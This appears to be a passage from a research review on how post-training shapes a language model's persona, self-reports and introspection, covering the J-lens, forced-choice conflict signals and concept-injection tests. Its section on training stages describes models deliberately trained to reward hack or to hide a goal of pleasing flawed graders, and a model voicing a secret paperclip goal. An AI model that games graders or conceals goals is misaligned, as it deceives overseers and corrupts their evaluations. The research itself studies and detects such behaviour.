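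Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues ran the most direct test in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026). They put a known character into pretraining and checked whether post-training could pick it out. They added short first-person comments, each introduced by a special assistant token, to about 10% of the pretraining documents. In these comments, the character judged the document by a written constitution and often cited its articles. The researchers then fine-tuned the resulting model and an ordinary one on the same conversations, in which the assistant spoke in a similar way.

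For each of five articles, the researchers repeated SFT without the conversations that cited that article. The model with the planted character still cited the missing article at 21% of its usual rate on average, while the ordinary model never cited it. SFT had therefore attached the character to the assistant, including details absent from the SFT data. This attachment depended on how well the SFT data matched the pretraining data. In moral dilemmas, the planted character reduced misaligned choices by 18 percentage points, but only when the SFT answers resembled the comments from pretraining.

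In a smaller version of the experiment, third-person comments did little to improve the model's adherence to the constitution. Writing the comments in the first person therefore seems to affect how well the assistant takes on a character, at least in this setup. The experiment shows that post-training can select a character already in the base model, but the setup made this unusually easy. Ordinary pretraining text contains no single consistent character marked with the assistant's own token, so post-training may have to construct much more of a normal assistant's character.

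### Evidence that post-training builds something new

The rival view is that post-training creates structures that no character in the pretraining text had. Some features and refusal directions are largely absent from base models, which gives this view some support. However, there are few such features, and a new feature can represent information the base model already had.

Marks and colleagues wrote a user message that offered Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip, and cut the message off just before the result. One task was harmless and the other was to plan a mass poisoning. The model had to continue the user's message rather than reply as the assistant. It still gave "heads", which led to the harmless task, a probability of 88%, and "tails" 1%. Across 50 variants with different tasks, it consistently favored the outcome that the assistant would prefer, while its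 base model stayed near 50%.

If post-training had only selected which character speaks in the assistant's turns, the user's coin should have stayed fair. Marks and colleagues consider several explanations for why it didn't. The assistant's traits may have leaked into everything the model writes, the model may now predict that stories will go the way the assistant would like, or the network may have acquired preferences of its own. The first two are consistent with the selection account, but they also show how hard it is to refute, because an account that allows leakage can explain almost any assistant-like behavior in an unexpected place.

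Marks and colleagues also describe an intermediate possibility, in which post-training adds a simple mechanism that switches between characters. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020, and developers train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob would be answering honestly, so a self-report can be accurate for the character the model is playing and still be wrong about the network as a whole.

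The selection account explains well why an assistant sounds like a helpful expert, but it explains self-modeling least well. Pretraining text contains no reports on the network's own activations, so selecting a character from that text can't by itself make such reports accurate. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) argues that post-trained models can recognize when they are generating the text themselves, while base models can't. The next section covers comparisons with the J-lens, which also examine what the assistant's perspective adds.

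### Learning to speak as an AI

Models learn what AIs are like from pretraining text. Features for chatbots such as Amazon's Alexa and for computer-controlled characters in video games are often active when an assistant talks to a user. When Marks and colleagues made Claude Opus 4 begin its reasoning with a remark about hiding its secret goal, it wrote that the goal was to make paperclips, a stock example from stories and essays about dangerous AI. Its post-training seems unlikely to have rewarded that goal.

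In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter base models on either ordinary data or data with most text about AI filtered out, then asked each to choose an action as an AI assistant. The model trained on ordinary data chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 31% for the model trained on filtered data. The text about AI changed what the model predicted an AI would do, but the prompt told it to act as an AI assistant, so the test doesn't show that a base model takes itself to be an AI.

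*Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) tested a model trained on four trillion tokens, using less prompting. One test had it complete the sentence "As an AI language model, I don't have". Chatbots often continue this with a denial of feelings, and the web contains many examples. Before SFT, the model gave "access" 96% of the probability and "feelings" 0.13%, apparently following how English speakers usually say what they lack. When the base model did describe itself as an AI in the first person, 74% of the cases were inside a story. It could play a chatbot when the text called for one, but it did not answer as one by default.

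SFT supplied the assistant's way of talking about itself with only 0.65 billion tokens. So little data may have been enough because the words in SFT appear in the assistant's own turns, whereas most pretraining text about AIs describes them from outside or quotes them. Preference training then suppressed assertions that remained after SFT. Even after both stages, an assistant's statements about itself can change when the question is part of a story or role-play.

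Assistants also slip back into human self-descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has written about "our ancestors" when explaining why people crave sugar, and a Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it was wearing a navy blazer. Lu and colleagues produced such slips deliberately by steering Qwen 3 32B away from the assistant end of the axis. When asked its name while playing a debugger, the model normally gave its real name and maker, but after steering it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years of experience.

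## What does post-training add to the assistant's view of its own behavior?

Post-training appears to add unspoken reactions to the assistant's own conduct, such as signs of conflict when researchers make it choose against its preferences. Most of the evidence comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), which compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its base model. The researchers used a new tool, the Jacobian lens (J-lens), to look for words that a model's activations favor but the model doesn't write.

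### How the J-lens works

The J-lens estimates which words an activation makes a model more likely to say, either immediately or later in the text. Suppose a researcher slightly changes the residual stream $h_{\ell,t}$ after layer $\ell$ at position $t$. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final-layer vector at that position and at every later position $t'$. For very small changes the effect is proportional to the change, and a matrix of derivatives called the Jacobian gives the proportions. Gurnee and colleagues average this matrix over positions and over 1,000 passages of text resembling pretraining data, each 128 tokens long:

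$$J_\ell=\underset{p,\;t\le t'}{\text{average}}\;\frac{\partial z_{t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}$$

Here $p$ is the passage and $z_{t'}$ is the final-layer vector at position $t'$.

To read an activation, they multiply it by $J_\ell$, normalize the result, and multiply by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which converts a final-layer vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell)=\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

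The readout is the list of tokens with the highest scores. Each token has its own direction at each layer, and the more an activation points along that direction, the higher the token ranks. According to *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), moving an activation in this direction also raises the token's score most steeply on average, so researchers can use the direction to steer the model as well as to read its activations.

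Averaging separates what a model could say from what it is about to say. In this invented example, the numbers show how much a small push along one direction raises the scores of three words:

| Prompt | "France" | "Paris" | "euro" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for a country's capital | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Asks for a country's currency | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Asks where a chef trained | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 3 | 2 | 1.7 |

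The first prompt alone would suggest that the direction means "Paris". The average identifies it as "France", the concept behind all three answers.

Two older tools read activations in a similar way. The logit lens leaves out $J_\ell$ and treats every layer as if it were the last, which works poorly in earlier layers. The tuned lens learns to predict the model's output from each layer. When a question required Claude to identify Mars before giving its color, the tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the network, while the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The tuned lens's learned predictor picks up whatever usually follows from an activation, whereas the J-lens's derivative measures the effect of the activation itself. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, discusses this difference in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations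 Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of responses that Anthropic invited.

Experiments also provide causal evidence that these directions affect what the model reports. When Claude was asked to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" appeared in the readout and Claude answered "Soccer". When Gurnee and colleagues replaced that direction with the one for "Rugby", it answered "Rugby". They then split concept representations into a part built from a few J-lens directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance, but swapping it moved the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder at equal strength did so in 5%, which indicates that a model can hold information it has little ability to report.

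The readout contains only single tokens, so "blackmail" appears as "black", and it doesn't show how the listed concepts relate to one another. It is mostly noise in the first third of the network, and in the last few layers it gives only the next word. Some readouts from the layers between also make no sense. Nanda expects many false positives and considers the lens more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them.

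### Reactions to the user's message

In the clearest example, a user reports taking either 1,000 mg of Tylenol (a normal dose) or 8,000 mg (a dangerous overdose) and says that "all my pain is gone". At the word "is", the post-trained model's top words included "safe" and "maximum" for the normal dose and "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" for the overdose. The base model's top words were "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses.

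The base model could still recognize the danger. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, explains that the warning words appeared in the base model once it began writing the assistant's reply. While the model read the user's message, its readout seemed to be about the user instead. In this example, post-training changed when the reaction appeared but did not create the ability to react.

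Gurnee and colleagues looked for the same pattern in three small sets of prompts. In one set of nine, the user mentioned a recent death while asking about something practical, such as how to preserve a relative's letters. The researchers tracked how highly "sorry", "loss", "grief" and "sympathy" ranked in the readout. These words were at the top during the reply in both models, but during the user's message they ranked at or near the top more often in the post-trained model. Ten prompts about unnoticed hazards, such as sanding old paint without a respirator, gave a similar result.

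The last set of seven prompts concerns the model's own behavior more directly: the user asked the model to think of an item from a category but not reveal it yet. While the post-trained model processed this instruction, the answer it would later give was typically already near the top of the readout. The base model typically had no such early sign of its answer.

A likely reason for the shift is that a base model has to predict the user's words as well as the assistant's, while SFT computes its loss only on the assistant's answers. After post-training, a model no longer needs to predict what the user will say next, so it can use the token positions in the user's turn to prepare its reply. Gurnee and colleagues propose this explanation but don't test it.

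These results and Laubrock's finding that post-training mostly left the activations at the words of a text unchanged can both be true, because Laubrock tracked properties of the text, such as who wrote it. A probe for authorship can keep working while post-training adds a reaction at the same positions, especially since the J-lens directions never capture more than 10% of an activation's variance.

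### Reactions to the assistant's own behavior

Gurnee and colleagues ran three experiments in which the assistant's own behavior was unusual, because reacting to a user's overdose is not self-modeling.

In the first experiment, Claude played one of 40 characters, including a demon, a cynic and a poet, or continued one of 12 long conversations in which the assistant had drifted out of character. At the token that opens the assistant's turn, "disclaimer" and "fictional" often ranked among the readout's top ten words. They didn't when the system prompt identified the assistant as Claude, and they never ranked highly in the base model on the same transcripts. "Disclaimer" appeared nowhere in the transcripts, so the readout wasn't copying it from them.

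The instruction to play a demon already makes the situation fictional, so the roleplay result may only show that the model represents its task. The drifting conversations are better evidence because the change happened gradually. But the model could still detect from the visible text that the assistant no longer sounded like Claude, just as it could detect a change in another speaker. The Assistant Axis measures how far the activations have moved from those of the usual character, whereas these words seem to describe the departure.

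The second experiment made Claude act against its preferences. The researchers asked it to choose between pairs of outcomes with no agreed right answer, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food. When it clearly preferred one outcome, they wrote the beginning of its answer for it, choosing the other. Immediately afterwards, the word "BUT" appeared strongly in the readout. It was much weaker in the base model, and also when the researchers chose the outcome Claude preferred.

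Claude rarely acted on this signal. It then argued for the forced choice in 88% of cases and ended its turn in 11%. In the one remaining case, it wrote that it had no preferences.

In two other controls, the forced answer was a plain mistake, either a false fact, such as the wrong capital city, or an implausible preference attributed to someone else, such as a cost-of-living campaigner who wants higher food prices. Claude argued for these answers only 3% of the time and otherwise nearly always corrected itself or stopped. Words such as "false" and "although" appeared in the readouts of both models, but the strong "BUT" did not. The base model therefore already represented some kinds of error, and the signal specific to the assistant's preferences came with post-training.

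However, the preferences were Claude's, and the base model may not have shared them. If it didn't, it had nothing to object to, even if it was equally able to register a conflict with its own preferences. A fairer test would find choices where the base model has a stable preference and force it to choose the other option. This may be difficult, since the base model showed almost no preference between tasks in the coin-flip test from the previous section.

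In the third experiment, the model had to copy a fixed sentence while either thinking or not thinking about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The researchers tested 30 famous names and 10 common nouns. Both models copied the sentence perfectly every time, so any difference had to be in the activations. The forbidden concept reached the top five words of the readout in nearly every trial in both models. The models differed in how often words associated with failure also did:

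| Instruction | Word in the top five | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't think about the concept | Any word beginning with "fail" | 17% | 93% |
| Don't think about the concept | "damn" | 30% | 82% |
| Think about the concept | Either | 0% | 0% |

This is the most interesting of the three results, because the text doesn't show whether the model succeeded. If the forbidden concept in the activations causes the words, the model has registered something about its own internal state. But the instruction could also cause them, since a person told not to think about something usually fails, and a model could learn that from text. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the model almost never suppressed the concept. Gurnee and colleagues say they have not shown that the failure causes the words, and they call this interpretation more speculative than those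 of the other two experiments.

Another of their experiments suggests a way to find out. Telling Claude models not to think about a concept barely reduced its presence compared with mentioning it, but telling them it was irrelevant reduced it much more. Researchers could use prompts that suppress the concept in only some trials and check whether "damn" appears mainly in the trials where the concept is still present. They could also remove the concept's direction while the model copies the sentence. If the failure words still appeared, they would be a response to the instruction.

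### Is this self-monitoring?

Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory that inspired the experiments, interpret the results in terms of two properties. Global availability means a system can select a piece of information and use it flexibly for many purposes. Self-monitoring means it gathers information about itself and includes it in its reasoning. They conclude that the base model has global availability but doesn't seem to have self-monitoring, and that the assistant shows "preliminary signatures" of self-monitoring.

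The first half of this conclusion is well supported. The base model's readout also contains words that are neither in the text nor about to appear, and Gurnee and colleagues infer that next-token prediction is enough to produce this kind of shared internal store. They found no single point of view in the base model's store, but add that a base model might have one of its own that would be hard to recognize.

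The case for self-monitoring is weaker. Dehaene and Naccache's definition requires the information to enter the model's reasoning, but the "BUT" signal hardly affected what Claude argued. Nobody tested whether the failure words affect anything. The evidence would be much stronger if removing them made Claude less likely to admit afterwards that it had thought about the bridge. The base model also has some of these signals, since failure words appeared in some of its suppression trials.

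Dehaene and Naccache also recommend testing whether the readout tracks a model's confidence, its errors and the limits of its knowledge. Researchers could check the results of these tests against correct answers, whereas in a test based on a word such as "damn" they have to interpret what the word means.

The results provide even less evidence about whether a model feels anything. In the same collection, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long call the "BUT" result striking but point out that thinking something is bad differs from feeling bad.

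### Which stage is responsible?

The comparison between Claude and its base model covers all of post-training at once. In a separate experiment, Gurnee and colleagues examined intermediate checkpoints of a model that MacDiarmid and colleagues had deliberately trained to reward hack, meaning to exploit flaws in how its work is graded. They gave each checkpoint 40 ordinary coding prompts, forced the answer to begin with "I", and counted words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" among the top ten at that position:

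| Checkpoint | Added training | Deception words |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None of the steps below | Almost none |
| After documents | Fine-tuning on invented documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks | Many |
| After coding RL | RL on coding tasks, during which the model learned to cheat | Most |
| After safety training | RL from human feedback | Fewer, but still present |

Half of the prompts asked for code for the user's own system and mentioned no tests, so there was nothing to cheat on. For one such prompt, which requested a function to check credit card numbers, the baseline's readout contained "code", "request" and "prompt", while the other three checkpoints' readouts had words such as "fake", "fraud" and "deliberately". The signal was stronger at "I" than over the first 20 words the model chose itself. Gurnee and colleagues suggest this may mean the signal is tied to the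 model's identity. It didn't appear on prompts unrelated to coding.

The deception words appeared before RL had rewarded any cheating, so they could hardly reflect the model's experience of being rewarded for it. More likely, the documents had taught the model to associate coding assistants with deception, much as ordinary text about AI teaches base models what AI systems are like. RL then strengthened that association. For monitoring, this means that a readout full of deception words might reflect the model's training documents rather than an intention to deceive.

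Nanda is not particularly impressed by this result because he suspects that this kind of broad misalignment is easy to detect. He is more impressed by the result for a second model, which developers had trained to please flawed grading systems and hide that it was doing so. Even when the user asked for 17 times 23, this model's readout included "reward" and "bias" alongside words such as "assistant" and "bot". A comparison model without the hidden goal showed neither "reward" nor "bias". But Nanda warns that narrow training may make a model represent its training topic everywhere. To check this for the reward-hacking model, researchers could train another copy on documents about cheating by human programmers. If the same words appeared in the readout at "I", they would probably reflect the topic and not the model's view of itself.

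The three self-monitoring experiments still need to be repeated at each training stage, which open models make possible. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) applied the J-lens to the base, SFT, DPO and final checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, but to study reasoning rather than self-monitoring. It used a lens fitted to the base model for all four checkpoints and treated the readouts as descriptions of the activations, not as evidence that the model uses the information.

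The result could depend on whether the checkpoints share one lens or each have their own. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that $J_\ell$ depends on every layer after $\ell$, so it is specific to one model. With a shared lens, any change in the readout must come from the activations or the final output step, but the lens may fit later checkpoints less well. With separate lenses, the readout could change even if the activations stayed the same, because the later layers would process them differently. Gurnee and colleagues write only that they applied the lens "identically" to Claude and its base model, which could mean either. Running the suppression test both ways would show whether the failure words depend on this choice.

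It is also uncertain whether smaller open models would show these reactions. Nanda and two junior researchers reproduced some of the basic J-lens results on Qwen 3.6 27B, including a weak effect of swapping concepts on the model's answers, but could not reproduce the poetry and arithmetic results. They didn't compare Qwen with a base model or repeat the self-monitoring experiments, so the evidence for these reactions still comes from a single pair of Claude models.

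## At which stage do models begin to report concepts injected into their activations?

In OLMo 3.1, reliable reports of injected concepts first appear after preference training. Base models claim to notice an injection about as often when there is none as when there is one, and supervised fine-tuning doesn't correct this. Lindsey designed the test and ran it on Claude models. Later work on open models narrowed down the training stage at which the ability appears and traced part of the mechanism.

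### The test on Claude models

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey used the prompt described earlier for Gemma, which also includes a question about what the injected thought is about. Lindsey added the concept's direction to the activations from just before the words "Trial 1" to the end of the reply. The main test used 50 words, such as "bread", "dust" and "secrecy", at four injection strengths and a range of layers.

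A second Claude model graded the replies, counting one as a success only if it was coherent and claimed to notice a thought before naming the right concept or something close to it. The order matters because a strongly steered model may say "bread" and then conclude from its own words that it was thinking about bread, which fails Lindsey's condition that a report must not rest on the model's earlier output. Whether someone injected a thought is also harder to answer on impulse than "What are you thinking about?", which a model can answer just by following an urge to say "bread".

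Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 correctly reported the injected concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. When Lindsey injected a direction derived from text in capital letters, Opus 4.1 reported a thought related to loudness or shouting. None of the public Claude models made a false report in 100 control trials, although their actual rate of false reports could be as high as about 3%.

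Lindsey ruled out several simpler explanations for models' reports of injected concepts. Injections didn't increase yes answers to 20 unrelated questions with the answer no, such as whether penguins live at the North Pole, so they don't simply make a model say yes to anything. Opus 4.1 also still detected injections in 18% of 50 trials when the prompt invited it to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, so it wasn't saying yes only to get a chance to talk about the concept.

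The result depends on telling the model what to look for. When the model was asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injections raised the rate of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 replies suggested any awareness of the injected concept.

None of the base models scored above zero, and they generally made frequent false reports. Some "helpful-only" variants, which were trained to avoid refusals, also made many false reports, but those of Sonnet 3.5, Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 reported a concept significantly more often when one had been injected than when none had. Some older public models were reluctant to take part, and their helpful-only variants did better. A public model and its helpful-only variant start from the same base model, so the difference between them must come from post-training. Refusal training appears to suppress true reports, because a model that learns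 to deny having thoughts may also deny having an injected one.

### False reports disappear at DPO

Uzay Macar, Li Yang and colleagues extended the test to open models in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. For Gemma 3 27B, they used 500 concepts, with 100 injected trials for each. At the three lower injection strengths, the base model's hit rate stayed between 39.5% and 41.7%, below its false-alarm rate of 42.3%. The assistant's hit rate averaged 39% but varied widely between concepts. It detected 55 concepts at least 90% of the time and never detected 63 others.

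Gemma's detection rate was 100% for garlic and 97% for trees, but zero for silk, mirrors and irony. With "mirrors" injected, the model denied detecting any thought and then remarked that it had been considering the limits of self-perception, so the concept influenced the reply even though the model didn't report it. Gemma did best with concrete, distinctive things, whereas Claude Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal", so the two models may detect injections somewhat differently.

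The base model's plain-text prompt doesn't explain its failure. When Macar and colleagues gave the assistant plain text too, it detected fewer injections but still made no false reports. However, the assistant's default "no" is easy to disturb. It made false reports when the prompt presented the test as a story or a conversation between Alice and Bob. The zero rate also applies only to trials numbered 1 to 10. The words "Trial 30" reliably led Gemma to report a thought about apples, which was also the most common false report from the helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4.

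Macar and colleagues tested the four released checkpoints of OLMo 3.1 32B with Lindsey's 50 words. The base and SFT checkpoints both made many false reports. At the DPO checkpoint, false reports fell to about zero while some true ones remained. At one layer and strength, the hit rate minus the false alarm rate rose from −11.5 percentage points after SFT to +9.8 after DPO. Even then, the model both detected and correctly named the concept in only 3.5% of injected trials.

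### What preference training contributes

Because the released checkpoints differ in more than one way, Macar and colleagues trained copies of the OLMo SFT checkpoint themselves, using small adapters and one pass through 5,000 preference pairs from OLMo's public data. They varied how each copy used the pairs:

| Training | Hits minus false alarms (points) | Detected and named |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | +14.4 | 7.0% |
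| Another contrastive loss, with a KL penalty | +14.3 | 6.8% |
| DPO without the reference model | +12.8 | 5.8% |
| Official DPO checkpoint | +9.8 | 3.5% |
| DPO on the base model, skipping SFT | +8.4 | 2.4% |
| DPO with preferences shuffled at random | +0.6 | 3.6% |
| Official SFT checkpoint (starting point) | −11.5 | 1.7% |
| SFT on preferred answers | −13.5 | 4.6% |
| SFT on preferred answers, with a KL penalty | −15.6 | 4.8% |
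| SFT on rejected answers | −16.2 | 4.6% |
| DPO with preferences reversed | −21.8 | 1.0% |

All the successful versions trained the model to favor the preferred answer over the rejected one. Imitating the preferred answers was not enough, although the model saw the same good text. Shuffled and reversed pairs also failed, so a contrast alone does not explain the result. The form of the loss hardly mattered, since the loss in the second row, which requires a minimum gap between the two answers, worked as well as DPO.

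The table also rules out an explanation based on the KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting from its starting point. DPO has a similar restraint built in through its reference model, but removing that model made results only slightly worse, and adding a KL penalty to SFT didn't help.

No single domain in the data was responsible for the effect. Leaving out any one of eight domains, such as code, math or safety, still gave scores between +8.3 and +14.2. Training on one domain alone gave scores from +3.8 (safety) to +14.9 (multilingual). Fornasiere and colleagues describe the detection of steering vectors as emerging during "safety tuning", but the low score for safety data alone suggests that safety examples contribute less than the others. The effect is more sensitive to the constant $\beta$ in the DPO loss. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 reduced the score from +14.4 to −0.3.

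The last column shows why the controls are necessary. The copy trained to imitate preferred answers named the concept in 4.6% of injected trials, more often than the official DPO checkpoint, although it couldn't tell injected trials from controls. An injection makes a model more likely to produce the concept's word, so a model that often says yes will sometimes name the right concept without detecting the injection.

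### How much of the gain is a stricter threshold?

Hits minus false alarms depends on both how well a model detects injections and how readily it reports them, and the negative scores suggest that this matters here. A model that guesses should score about zero. Scores may have fallen below that because injections make some replies incoherent and the grader counted those replies as failures to detect.

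A model's score, its hit rate minus its false-alarm rate, can rise even if training only makes the model stricter about saying yes. Suppose a hypothetical model is inclined to say yes in 90% of controls and 99.5% of injected trials, but injections garble 21% of its replies. Its hit rate is then 79% of 99.5%, or about 79%, and its score is −11 points. If training cuts false alarms to 1% without changing the model's sensitivity, it will be inclined to say yes in about 15% of injected trials. Garbling reduces that to 12% hits, for a score of +11. The official SFT and DPO checkpoints have nearly the same two scores, so their scores don't prove that DPO made OLMo better at telling injected trials from controls.

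Two more results are reasons to take this possibility seriously. Training on shuffled preferences raised the score from −11.5 to about zero, nearly half of the gain from standard DPO, without teaching the model which answers were better. DPO also made OLMo stricter in Fornasiere and colleagues' noise tests. Researchers could separate the two effects by comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no" in each retrained copy.

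The threshold explanation fits Gemma less well. Injections could hide a substantial sensitivity in the base model only if they garbled a large share of its replies. Stronger injections should garble more replies, but the hit rate barely changed across the three lower strengths.

The evidence that DPO is the cause is also weakest for Gemma. Macar and colleagues applied DPO directly to the Gemma base model with several values of $\beta$ and got +4.6 at best, compared with −2.7 before training and +38.2 for the official assistant. Their best run reproduced less than a fifth of the official assistant's improvement. They suggest that Google's full recipe includes other stages or data that they couldn't replicate. Their training may also have been too limited, since it used a small adapter and 5,000 pairs from another developer's dataset. The evidence that DPO is sufficient comes mostly from OLMo,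 where the effect is much smaller than in the official Gemma assistant.

### The circuit behind the reports

Macar and colleagues traced the mechanism in the Gemma assistant. They first took injected trials and replaced the output of one attention or MLP layer at a time with its average from trials without an injection. Replacing the output of the MLP at layer 45, eight layers after the injection, had the largest effect, lowering detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. This MLP was also the only component that clearly raised detection when they copied its output from an injected trial into one without an injection. Replacing single attention layers had little effect.

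They then broke the MLP layers into features using transcoders, which are sparse dictionaries trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input. Two kinds of feature mattered.

**Gate features** push the answer toward "No". The researchers picked out the 200 that did so most strongly. The top one is in layer 45, and in ordinary text it fires around emphatic refusals and negations such as "oh no" and "can't say no". In the injection test, it is most active when there is no injection and weakens as the injection grows stronger, whether the researchers add the concept's direction or subtract it.

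**Evidence carriers** are features in earlier layers, mostly just after the injection, that reduce the gates' activity. There are hundreds of thousands of them, and each responds to disturbances in one direction. Some relate to the injected concept, such as a geology feature for "granite" and an astronomy feature for "constellations". Others respond to interjections or changes of topic in informal writing.

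A small invented circuit shows how the carriers can produce the upside-down V. Let $s$ be the size of a disturbance along some direction, with a sign. One carrier fires with strength $s$ when $s$ is positive, and another with strength $-s$ when it is negative. If the gate starts at 10 and each carrier subtracts its own strength, the gate's activity is

$$g = 10 - \max(0, s) - \max(0, -s) = 10 - |s|$$

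The gate is at 10 without a disturbance and at 4 when $s$ is 6 or −6. With enough carriers for different directions, the same gate can respond to almost any unusual activation, whatever the concept.

To test these roles, Macar and colleagues reset features in injected trials to the values they have without an injection. They also did the reverse, copying values from injected trials into controls:

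| Features | Detection in injected trials, before and after the reset | Detection in controls after copying |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 200 gates | 39.5% → 10.1% | Up to 25.1% |
| About 441,000 evidence carriers | 38.6% → 13.8% | About 10.5% |

Resetting the gates restores their push toward "No", so the model stops reporting real injections. Copying the weakened gates into a control run with no injection removes some of that push, and the model falsely reports an injected thought. Resetting or copying the 200 features that push hardest toward "Yes" has no clear effect, so the model seems to report an injection because its default "No" is weakened, rather than because those features push it toward "Yes".

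The carriers have a much more diffuse effect, since no small group of them is essential. But they are clearly connected to the gates, because resetting them roughly doubled the activity of the top gate across six concepts. This happened even for "monuments", which the model never detected. The carriers did suppress the gate for that concept, but apparently not enough to change the answer.

Detecting an injection and naming the injected concept depend on largely different mechanisms. When the researchers wrote the beginning of the model's reply, including the claim to have detected a thought, and left it to name the concept, resetting the gates reduced correct names only from 57.7% to 46.2%. Detection worked best when they injected the concept in the middle layers, while naming improved as the injection moved toward the last layers, where the added direction can influence the next word almost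 directly.

Another test shows that detection doesn't depend on a single direction that favors "yes". If it did, injecting one concept's vector minus another's could trigger a report, or injecting the exact opposite could, but not both. Both did in 23.3% of cases for pairs of concepts that the model detected easily, and in 3.2% for pairs it detected poorly.

### Later work on attention heads

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, object that a transcoder only approximates the model's computation, and that a language model graded the replies. They avoided both problems by using a different task. Their prompt contained ten labeled words, and they injected a concept at one of them or at none. The model had to answer with that word's label or "none", and only its first token counted. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) uses a similar forced-choice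 task with small models.

In assistant versions of Qwen, Llama and Gemma, Zou and colleagues found two groups of attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer, that affect how the model reports an injection. A set of 32 heads in the middle layers, between 3% and 4% of all heads, influenced whether the model reported an injection. One or two heads in a later layer helped select which position it reported. When the researchers combined the first group's outputs from one trial with the second group's outputs from a trial where the injection was at a different word, the model usually gave the position from the second group's trial.

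Attention therefore seems to matter more than the Gemma experiments suggested. The two results are compatible, because Macar and colleagues removed one attention layer at a time, and other layers might have compensated. Zou and colleagues chose their 32 heads as a set. Their task also relies on attention, because the model must carry information from one of ten positions to the end of the prompt. But they selected the 300 concepts that each model located best and tested no base models, so their circuit can't show when in training either group of heads acquires its role.

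### Does the base model already have part of the circuit?

The top gate's upside-down V is prominent in the Gemma assistant but much weaker in the base model. Macar and colleagues conclude that post-training developed the gating mechanism rather than merely bringing out an existing one.

However, using transcoders trained on the assistant to read both models weakens their comparison. The shared transcoders let them follow the same feature, but a base-model gate that pointed in a somewhat different direction would look weak or absent. The layer-by-layer test doesn't depend on transcoders, and no single component had a meaningful effect on detection in the base model. That gives their conclusion only limited support, because the base model's yes answers didn't depend on the injection, so there was no working detection for the test to disrupt.

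The carriers may well form in pretraining, before the gates. A base model needs features for geology and astronomy to predict text, and injecting "granite" would probably activate some of them. If so, post-training added a default "No" that this existing evidence can override. A reader commenting on the researchers' online summary of *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* proposed much the same, comparing it with refusal, where base models can represent sensitive content without refusing to discuss it. The small amount of training OLMo needed also fits this view. But nobody has measured whether the carriers respond to injections in the Gemma base model, or whether they already act on anything like a gate there.

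*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) shows that models that process both images and text can fail to report an injected concept even when the information is available. Under one prompt, the model never reported an injected concept until a further direction was added to its activations. It then reported injections in 80% of trials and named the right concept in 38.7%, with one false alarm on 12 neutral images. Under another prompt, the same direction mainly produced false alarms, in up to 83% of cases, again including "apple". An intervention that produces true reports in one setting can therefore produce guesses in another. This may also be true of the single trained vector that greatly increased detection in Gemma, though that vector produced no false alarms on the test's own controls.

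It is also unclear whether the gate circuit amounts to introspection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models can detect injections accurately, but asks whether they represent their own states or merely react to something irregular. A gate that responds to disturbances in almost any direction fits mere reaction at least as well as self-representation.

### Why would comparing answers have this effect?

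Macar and colleagues say they did not identify how post-training produces the ability. The result remains puzzling because the DPO loss doesn't refer to the model's activations.

One possible explanation is that preferred answers contain fewer unsupported claims than rejected ones, so DPO teaches the model to say "No" unless it has evidence. An injection could then count as evidence because it activates features that the model normally uses for other purposes. This would explain why reversing the preferences made the score worse and why imitation failed, since imitation never lowers the probability of a specific bad answer. It doesn't explain as easily why nearly every data domain worked, unless preferred answers are better supported in all of them. Researchers could test the idea by training on pairs of equally well-supported answers that differ only in, say, clarity. If detection still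 improved, the explanation would be wrong.

The comparison of training stages comes from OLMo, but the gates and carriers were found in Gemma, for which suitable transcoders were publicly available. No one has yet looked for the gates in OLMo's SFT and DPO checkpoints, so the claim that preference training builds them is still an inference.

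## Why do base models pass other tests of introspection?

Base models pass tests that ask in which of several sentences a researcher disturbed their activations, because they can choose the odd one out without deciding whether anything unusual happened. OLMo's base model fails when asked whether a single sentence was disturbed. Pretraining can therefore produce the ability to locate a disturbance, but the ability to report whether one occurred appears only in post-training.

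### Finding the disturbed sentence

Fornasiere and colleagues disturbed activations with dropout and Gaussian noise. Dropout sets each entry of an activation vector to zero with some probability and scales up the rest to compensate. Gaussian noise adds a small random number to each entry. Unlike an injected concept, neither carries meaning or pushes the model toward a particular word.

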